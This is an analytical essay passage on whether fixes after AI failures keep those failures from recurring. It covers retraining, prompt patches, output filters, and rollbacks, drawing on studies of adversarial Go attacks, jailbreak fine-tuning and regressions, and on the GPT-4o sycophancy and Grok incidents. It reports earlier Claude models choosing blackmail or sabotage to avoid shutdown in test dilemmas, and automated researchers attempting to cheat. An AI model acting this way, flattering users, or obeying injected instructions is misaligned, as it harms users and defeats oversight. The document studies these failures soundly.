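Their third objection is that the ranking ignores conditions that success depends on, such as managers' support and winning over influential clinicians. The US completion rates support this, since strong actions were completed less often than weak ones. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a completed weak action prevents 30 per cent of recurrences and an unfinished action prevents none. At a completion rate of 97.6 per cent, each recommended weak action prevents 29 per cent on average. To do equally well,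 a strong action with a completion rate of 73.3 per cent would have to prevent 40 per cent when completed, which is a clear but not enormous advantage.

Liberati and colleagues would prefer an unranked list of safety strategies from which hospitals choose according to their circumstances. They accept that the hierarchy can help a team brainstorm. This use is reasonable even to people who think the ranking is right, because a team that works through every level is less likely to stop at training.

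The workplace evidence applies only partly to machine learning. It shows that a measure works better when nobody has to decide to use it, and a retrained model meets that condition because it runs automatically. But the engineering controls that worked well in the workplace studies removed a hazard or separated people from it, and retraining does neither. The workplace results therefore can't establish whether retraining is an intermediate or a weak action.

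### What companies are reported to do after AI incidents

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, counted responses to AI failures in the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-maintained collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They used all 1,060 complete entries from before December 2024. They were interested in redress for the people harmed, so their ten categories of response include lawsuits, compensation and fines as well as changes to the technology.

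The party responsible most often responded with a public statement, which it made after 541 incidents (51 per cent). Removal of content or a product recall followed 121 incidents (11.4 per cent), and a change to the system's design or development followed 112 (10.6 per cent). Laws or company policies changed after 79 (7.5 per cent), and a company discontinued a product or feature after 47 (4.4 per cent).

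Xiao and colleagues built the categories by hand from 200 incidents, then had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, apply them to the whole set. The model first listed who had done what according to the repository's summary and the linked news articles. It then decided whether each category was present and gave supporting evidence from the text. In their published example prompt, which covers public outcry, the researchers tell the model to include only what the text explicitly states. An action that no journalist mentioned is unlikely to be counted under such a rule.

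To check the model, three people labelled 20 incidents for each category. Its labels matched theirs 87 per cent of the time overall. Agreement was 90 per cent for removals and recalls, 85 per cent for discontinuation and 80 per cent for design changes.

The totals may be less accurate than these figures suggest. Half of the incidents in each test were positive examples, whereas the model found a design change in only about one in ten incidents overall. When a category is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the count. If the model wrongly saw a design change in 5 per cent of the roughly 950 incidents without one, about 47 of the 112 design changes it counted would be false. It may also have missed real changes. Removals outnumber design changes by only nine incidents, so errors on this scale could easily reverse the order.

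### Why removal is not always a strong action

Removal and discontinuation rank near the top of every hierarchy, and together they outnumber design changes. These counts don't necessarily contradict the idea that companies avoid strong actions, because "removal" in this study covers very different measures. It includes Tesla's recall of about 50,000 vehicles to drop the "Assertive" mode of its driving software, the deletion of Australian children's photographs from training data, and the takedown of individual pieces of harmful content. If a company deletes one fake video but leaves the generator unchanged, the generator can produce another, so the deletion limits the harm but is at best an interim action.

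Xiao and colleagues point out that removals often leave the underlying design flaw in place. In their text they classify removal as a "remedy", with fines and compensation, but in their summary table they classify it as a "reform", with design changes and new laws. Their headline figure of 28 per cent of incidents with some reform must include removals, because the other three kinds of reform together cover at most 22.5 per cent. The 28 per cent therefore includes some removals that left the design flaw in place.

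The "design change" category also includes both weaker and stronger actions. To reduce gender bias in an algorithm that predicted names, LinkedIn added more diverse names to the algorithm's data. This data fix would rank low from a system-safety perspective. New safeguards around a model fall in the same category and could rank higher.

Xiao and colleagues did not grade these actions by strength. The next table grades them by analogy, once generously and once strictly. In the generous grading, every removal counts as removing a hazard, and every design change counts as an intermediate-strength software modification. In the strict grading, every removal counts as deleting a single output, and every design change counts as retraining or new data.

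| Category | Incidents | Generous grade | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | Strong | Weak |
| Design or development change | 112 | Intermediate | Weak |
| Law or policy change | 79 | Weak | Weak |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | Strong | Strong |
| Weak share of all 359 | | 22% | 87% |
| Strong share of all 359 | | 47% | 13% |

Neither extreme is likely to be right, and some incidents appear in more than one row. Still, the same counts could support or contradict the claim that weak actions predominate, depending on what the removals and design changes were. Finding out would require reviewing the individual incidents.

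Most incidents had no reported corrective action. The share is 72 per cent if the 28 per cent that saw some reform includes every removal.

### What news coverage leaves out

Counts of corrective actions based on press coverage probably exaggerate the share of strong actions, because companies can easily retrain a model or patch a prompt without announcing it, whereas users notice when a product disappears. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed undisclosed changes inside companies. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, the airline promised to update the system, and they cite this promise as an example of a public statement. If the airline then made the update without announcing it, news coverage would include the promise but not the fix.

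Press reports also seldom give the conclusions of a root-cause analysis. The model found an investigation by an AI company in only 72 of the 1,060 incidents. Even when a company investigates, it may not publish all it learns. The design-software company Figma reviewed an AI feature that critics suspected of copying existing designs, but never fully disclosed the findings. If a company doesn't state the cause of a failure, outsiders can't judge whether its fix addressed that cause.

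*When AI Fails, What Works?* uses a larger collection of news reports, which has the same limits. It draws on 9,705 articles from several incident databases, 6,893 of which mention an explicit response. The paper classifies these responses using 23 kinds of safety measure that other researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks, plus nine it added to cover what the articles described. It applies these 32 labels 23,994 times, or about 3.5 times per article that mentions a response.

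The kinds of response added to the original list account for 9,629 of the assignments (40 per cent). The four new groups are corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial. The published frameworks evidently contained little about switching off a feature or paying a fine, and nothing about a company denying that anything went wrong.

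The labels don't show how strong the responses were, because one label covers both withdrawals and mere promises. They also don't show whether any response worked, so they can't answer the question in the title. The unit is an article rather than an incident, so a failure that ten newspapers covered can count ten times, and famous failures carry the most weight. The collection also includes AIAAIC entries, so it is not fully independent of Xiao and colleagues' count.

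Engineers' records of production incidents (failures in services that customers are using) should come closer to a root-cause analysis, because they can link a fix to a cause. The rollback described in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, for example, followed an error with a known cause, incompatible code. The rollback restored the service, but the error would return with the newer version unless someone repaired the code, so the rollback by itself was an interim action. A count of production fixes would have to distinguish actions that restored the service from those that prevented the failure from recurring, or it would have the same problem as "removal" in the press-based counts.

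## Does retraining stop a failure from coming back?

Retraining usually makes a failure rarer on cases that resemble the training examples. The improvement on other cases varies a lot between experiments, and retraining can cause new failures.

### What retraining changes

Suppose the online shop's engineers find 200 conversations in which the chatbot falsely promised a refund. They write a correct reply to each and add the conversations and new replies to the training data, much as the robotaxi company Waymo collected data on school buses.

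For each training example, the training program calculates the probability *p* that the model assigns to the correct reply. The loss on that example is −log *p*. A correct reply with a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6, and one with a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of 0.1. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the average loss over all *N* training examples, and repeats this many times:

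average loss = −(1/*N*) × sum of log *p*(correct reply | conversation)

After retraining, the loss on the 200 new examples is low, and the chatbot would probably give those 200 customers the right answer. But the shop wants to prevent a whole class of failures, and the formula has no term for conversations outside the training data. Retraining changes the model's behaviour in those conversations only because the same parameters produce every reply. It can therefore help customers whose questions the engineers never thought of, but it can also spoil answers that used to be right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) makes the related point that minimising an average does not constrain what a model does on any specific case.

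### Examples that cover too little of the class

The clearest long-running attempt to remove a known weakness by retraining comes from the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. This "cyclic attack" won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although the attacking program otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. People can easily learn to defend against the attack.

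From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share was 0.08 per cent at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, and its win rate recovered from 0 to 92 per cent. The attacker used a slight variant of the original attack, and its extra training took only 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

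They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the convolutional design was causing the failure. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it is already superhuman at 64 visits.

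| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with positions from both those attacks added, May 2024 version | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
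| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining helped, because new attacks took more computing power to find and some of them failed when KataGo searched longer. But the same class of failure came back each time, and even a new architecture, a much bigger change than retraining, didn't remove it. As in the MRI example, whether a fix worked depends on how broadly the developers define the hazard. The first fix stopped KataGo from losing to the original attacker, but it still lost to other cyclic attacks.

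Go is a harsh test, because the attacker searches for whatever weakness remains. Most of the shop's customers aren't trying to trick the chatbot, so an ordinary failure may be less likely to return. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest that training against enough attacks might produce a full defence. Finding those attacks took much more computing power. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

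Retraining language models also depends on coverage. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model using its own harmful replies as examples of what to avoid. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) fell from 75 per cent to 36 or 41 per cent, depending on which of two standard methods the researchers used to collect the replies. A third method lowered the rate further, which the researchers attribute to the wider variety of failures it found.

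Retraining a model on examples of good behaviour in situations like those where it failed may not help much. In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models from the AI company Anthropic sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of these models on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas. The failure rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3 per cent. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in wider automated audits.

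Training worked better with a quite different dataset, in which the *user* faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It matched the best result on the original test with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better in a wider audit.

Kutasov and colleagues chose their data after something close to a root-cause analysis. They considered whether earlier training had accidentally encouraged the bad behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat, whereas the test let the model use software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the existing chat exercises substantially reduced the failures, even though the tools were not useful for the tasks. A developer who only collects more examples of a failure may never find a gap like this.

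Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues call the practice risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general, though they consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, which an earlier model failed up to 96 per cent of the time. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on dilemmas similar to the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of a general repair than the scores of later models, which were not trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data.

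### Different models that fit the same data

Even with good coverage, many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well and then behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in their random initial parameter values. Both were right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of them.

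Perhaps most of the shop's 200 bad conversations involved angry customers. One retraining run might produce a chatbot that follows the official refund policy. Another might produce one that refuses to discuss refunds with anyone who sounds angry but still makes false promises to polite customers. Both would have a low loss on the 200 examples. Refusing too much is a common version of this problem, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless requests.

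Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large variation in language models' safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A good result from one run is therefore much weaker evidence about the fine-tuning procedure than about the model it produced.

### Regressions

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a model makes errors on 5 per cent of a million cases. An update fixes 25,000 of those 50,000 errors but causes 15,000 regressions, so the error rate falls to 4 per cent.

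| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 935,000 | 15,000 | 950,000 |
| Old version wrong | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 960,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

The developer can accurately report that errors fell by a fifth, from 50,000 to 40,000, but 15,000 of the remaining failures are cases that did not fail before the update. If the developer retests only the 50,000 old failures, half of them pass and none of the new ones show up. The update does more harm than good if the average new failure is more than 1.67 times as harmful as the average repaired one (25,000 divided by 15,000).

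A regression can also be a recurrence of the original failure. If every error in the table is a false refund promise, all 40,000 remaining failures are the kind the shop was trying to prevent, including the 15,000 that the fix caused.

Yan and colleagues measured regressions after adding data. They trained an old image classifier on half of the available images in each category and a new one on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6 to 23.7 per cent, but 3.98 per cent of the test images went from right to wrong. The new model must therefore have corrected about 8.9 per cent, or roughly nine images for every four it newly got wrong. Starting the new model from the old model's parameters, as a developer fixing a deployed model often would, did not prevent regressions.

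A partial remedy called "focal distillation" penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a larger penalty on training examples that the old model got right. When the same design was trained twice on the same data, this method cut regressions from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of test images, with almost no change in accuracy. In the experiment with extra data, it cut regressions from 3.98 to 2.85 per cent, but repairs fell by more, from about 8.9 to 6.5 per cent.

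Language models have regressions too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of openly available models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. Every update therefore broke at least 8 per cent of the working solutions. This figure can't be compared directly with Yan and colleagues' percentages, because Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right and Yan and colleagues divide by all cases. The 15,000 regressions in the table above are 1.58 per cent of the cases the old version got right and 1.5 per cent of all cases, but the two percentages differ much more when the old model is often wrong.

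Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, that would identify likely regressions without a full retest. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates.

More recent models may regress less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a search result is relevant to a query. With one prompt, an updated small version of Google's Gemini got wrong 5.7 per cent of the judgements that the older version had got right, and the figure for a later update to a related model was 2.3 per cent. A different prompt produced much higher regression rates for nearly every family of models. These were general updates, and a small targeted fix might break fewer cases.

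Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. According to Fraser and colleagues, it can remove a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that as fine-tuning continued, accuracy on the task kept improving, but attacks also succeeded more often. The effect was extreme with deliberately harmful data and milder with mathematics and code. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes ten datasets, each with 1,000 subtle examples of one kind of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on any of them increased that behaviour most but also increased others. The researchers had selected examples that an automated safety reviewer would not flag, so a developer who checks new data only for obvious problems could miss them.

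*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can stay within a limit on average safety degradation while getting much worse on a few prompts. Suppose the loss falls by 0.02 on 980 safety prompts and rises by 0.9 on another 20. The average loss falls slightly, but the probability of the safe reply drops by about 60 per cent on those 20 prompts.

### Anthropic's repair of ten failures

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The models it trained were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained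 the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

The score came from three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The team then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which lowers the score of methods with uneven results. A method that closes 64 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 8 per cent on a third has an ordinary average of 45 per cent but a geometric mean of 32 per cent. If a method brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its whole score is zero. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.

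By this measure, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that another automated system reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues tested repairs on untrained variants by withholding one benchmark per failure from Claude. On these benchmarks, the top-scoring method improved on the original model for all ten failures. Some of the benchmarks used a different dataset or format, while others were unused parts of a familiar one, such as new games from the same collection. Selected methods also improved models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended audits, where another model invents new scenarios and converses with the repaired model, models repaired with the selected methods did better than the original on almost every failure.

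In the audits, which used new conversations, the size of the improvement varied by type of failure. On a scale from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst), the score for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing) fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, even though the same method had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the deception benchmarks.

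Chen and colleagues also deliberately limited the held-out tests to variants with the same underlying mechanism, because a fix for one mechanism need not transfer to another. For instance, they distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and tested only the first. This is a fair test of a fix for a known cause, but a developer who has misidentified the cause couldn't rely on it.

Their additional experiments support the concern about coverage. When Claude trained against a single prompt-injection benchmark, it closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0 per cent on an unseen one. On another unseen benchmark the figure was −11.9 per cent, meaning the model became worse. Three larger trials on jailbreaks also produced almost no average improvement on unseen benchmarks. Some rejected jailbreak methods had scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything,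 including harmless requests.

Adding data was not enough either, at least for sycophancy. When Claude could choose any data but had to use ordinary fine-tuning, it closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap. When it could also penalise departures from a frozen copy of the original model, it closed 18.7 per cent, and with no restrictions on the training method, 26.4 per cent. Each condition had only one run, on one small model, but the result suggests that collecting more examples does not necessarily fix a failure.

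Anthropic's summary says the repairs did not degrade capabilities, but the paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The repairs passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be chance, but ten out of ten would be unlikely if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The ten results are not fully independent, though, because the tests share the same questions and some of the same models.

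Anthropic's researchers and models also did most of the checking. A separate automated evaluator scored the methods, Claude monitors read the code and looked for cheating, and a Claude model conducted and judged the audits. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a reported method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues think their task is less exposed to such errors because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a fix works. They have also published their code and benchmarks for others to check. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on the quality of the benchmarks.

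The study did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it did not measure failures in real use. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", fits the evidence better.

### When would retraining be more than a weak action?

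A developer who wants credit for an intermediate action should define the class of failure before seeing the results. Someone who did not build the training set should then write or choose new cases from across that class, and search for new variants after retraining. The Go attacks show why this search should come after retraining, since the retrained program passed every test against the old attack.

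The tests also need to be hard enough that the original chatbot often fails them. The shop's original chatbot makes a false promise in 1 of every 1,000 refund conversations, so it would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 ordinary ones without making any. If the retrained chatbot made none in 500 such conversations, that would be weak evidence that retraining had worked.

Several training runs would show whether the method works reliably or one run succeeded by chance. The developer should also run the full set of tests on the exact model it intends to release. Those tests should include a large sample of cases that the old model handled correctly, count the regressions and record how severe they are, and give separate results for the groups or tasks where a failure would do the most harm. After release, the failure rate in use also has to fall, according to a statistical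 test that accounts for how often the failure had a chance to occur.

Retraining that passed all these tests could reasonably be rated an intermediate action for the model the developer tested. It would not be a strong action, because the learned component would still have the same control over what the system does.

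## Do prompt changes and output filters stop a failure from coming back?

Retraining is meant to remove a model's tendency to fail, but a prompt patch or a filter only suppresses it, so it has to work every time. A filter that blocks one fixed output can do this for years, but the system loses a function. Prompt patches have done worse in the few cases that companies have described publicly.

### How a prompt patch works

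A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given everything in its input:

p(next token | standing instructions, conversation, search results, reply so far)

The standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, are part of the model's input text. Developers train models to give them extra weight, but an instruction like "Never promise refunds" only makes a promise less likely, by an amount that depends on the rest of the input. If a customer quotes another shop's generous refund policy, for example, that text may make a promise more likely.

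This makes a patch hard to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online shop's chatbot makes 100 false promises a year, 50 in 95,000 ordinary conversations and 50 in 5,000 conversations where the customer quotes another shop's policy. The patch removes 95 per cent of the failures in the ordinary conversations but only 20 per cent in the others. Engineers who test it on ordinary conversations will report a 95 per cent improvement. In use, 42 or 43 failures a year will remain, an improvement of 57.5 per cent.

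Prompt changes also had uneven effects on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions, using system prompts from different dates in 2025. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

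A few lines of text can therefore change a model's answers a lot on some topics and hardly at all on others. This suggests that a developer can't assume an instruction will work equally well on every topic it was meant to cover. The Times measured political slant rather than how often Grok followed an instruction, so its test doesn't give a general failure rate for prompt patches.

### What gets past a filter

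The simplest filter compares a model's input or output with a fixed list. A learned filter scores how likely each reply is to be harmful and blocks those that score above a threshold. It can let a harmful reply through (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false alarm).

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, the same 1-in-1,000 rate as the shop's false promises. The filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful replies and blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

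| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The two errors follow from simple formulas:

harmful replies delivered = replies × failure rate × miss rate

harmless replies blocked = replies × (1 − failure rate) × false-alarm rate

The filter has made the failure 20 times rarer, but 50 harmful replies still reach users, or one for every 20,000 that the chatbot writes. More than nine in ten of the blocked replies were harmless, because the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless replies, and that 1 per cent far outnumbers all the harmful ones.

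The developer can lower the threshold to catch more harmful replies. Suppose the stricter setting catches 99 per cent of them and blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones. Then 10 harmful replies get through, and the filter blocks 49,950 harmless ones. At the first setting, the filter blocked about 10 harmless replies for each harmful one it stopped. The stricter setting stops 40 more harmful replies, but blocks another 999 harmless ones for each. That could be worthwhile if a harmful reply might get someone killed, but far too many if it costs the shop a £20 refund.

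Training the chatbot better would reduce the misses but not the false alarms. If retraining halved the number of harmful replies to 500, the original filter would miss only 25 of them but would still block 9,995 harmless replies.

The misses are also unlikely to be random. A learned filter tends to miss wording unlike its training examples, and it will probably miss similar wording next time. All 50 missed replies could come from one kind of conversation, in which the filter catches almost nothing despite its 95 per cent average.

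### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could endanger people's mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the failure to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. During reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's replies using several reward signals, each with its own weight, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

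In a hypothetical example, a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 5.8. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI also said that it had no test for sycophancy when it released the update. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version.

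By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was therefore an interim measure until the rollback was complete. OpenAI says it meant the change to reduce much of the harm quickly, but doesn't report how well it worked.

The old prompt may have contributed to the failure. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to changes in wording that could explain the flattery. OpenAI, however, attributed the flattery to training.

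If OpenAI is right about the cause, the rollback addressed it by removing the training changes that had produced the behaviour. It didn't necessarily remove all sycophancy, though; OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In its first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

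The later changes concerned testing. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. Testers' impressions could be enough to block a release even if the trial data looked good. In some cases, volunteers would also try a model before its general release.

These measures address the decision to release the flattering model, which neither the prompt patch nor the rollback did. A test that can block a release is better than a resolution to pay closer attention, if the test covers the kinds of flattery that matter and managers accept the result. But OpenAI published both accounts within days of the rollback, so they contain plans rather than results. Neither gives the rate of sycophantic replies before, during or after the update. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how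 much the rollback achieved or whether the new tests kept the failure from returning.

### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, so its failures are unusually visible. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog.

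The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning. The company had given a similar explanation in February. In that case, according to Fortune (2025), an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and had not asked anyone first.

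xAI restored the earlier prompt in May and announced three further measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It would add checks so that employees could no longer change the prompt without a review. It would also set up a team to watch at all hours for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. All three depend at least partly on people noticing something and acting on it.

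Restoring the prompt seems to have fixed the immediate problem. On 15 May Grok had also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, but by 21 May it was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects. But undoing a prompt change doesn't always bring back the old behaviour. After xAI removed February's instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than they had been before it. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using controls it hadn't disclosed, such as fine-tuning.

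The next serious failure came less than two months later, on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code around the model had brought obsolete instructions back into use. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. They then ran ablations (removing parts of a system to see which ones matter) and identified three lines as the cause.

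One line in the prompt described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI found that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values in some circumstances. When a post was hateful, reflecting its tone meant writing something hateful. The second and third lines don't look risky, and the person who wrote the one about tone was presumably thinking of ordinary posts.

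xAI deleted the obsolete code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. The faulty update had been live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, so even with a monitoring team promised in May, hours passed between the first internal observation and the shutdown.

The other measures from May didn't prevent the failure either. A review of prompt edits may not catch a change that arrives through other code. Publishing the prompts didn't help because the line about political correctness was missing from the published history, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models. He concluded that xAI's manual publishing process was inadequate and recommended automating it.

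xAI and its owner also disagreed about the cause. The company's statement blamed the instructions. Musk, in a post on 12 July that Maginative (2025) reproduces, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying model, before xAI adds its instructions.

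Both could be right, because the instructions may have triggered a tendency that the model had acquired in training. Deleting them would then remove one trigger but leave the tendency, so another prompt or an unusual conversation could bring it out again. On Musk's account, a lasting fix required a better model, and he expected the next one to be much better.

The name "MechaHitler" came back within days, for a different reason. When users asked Grok 4, xAI's new model, for its surname, it searched the internet, found a meme about the earlier failure and gave that name as its answer. It also looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) tracked the prompt patches that followed. xAI instructed Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity and not to search the web for such questions. The company later added "even when asked" to that instruction. Another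 new line told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI seems to have added the three extra words after noticing a situation its first wording didn't handle. Engineers can keep extending an instruction like this, but only to cover situations they think of or users report.

Prompt patches also may not last even if they work, because a company can undo them with a small text edit. On 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, according to the Times analysis.

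In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a claim common among Holocaust deniers. Newsday reports that the French government took action over the posts. The same month, Grok said Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed this praise on adversarial prompting (users deliberately provoking bad answers), according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The July instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs doesn't obviously cover flattering him.

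The French post was a recurrence of the July failure, four months after the corrective action, if that failure is defined as antisemitic content or Holocaust denial from Grok. If it is defined more narrowly as hateful replies caused by those three lines, none of these later episodes counts. Users of X would probably choose the broader definition, since they care about what Grok posts regardless of which line of the prompt caused it.

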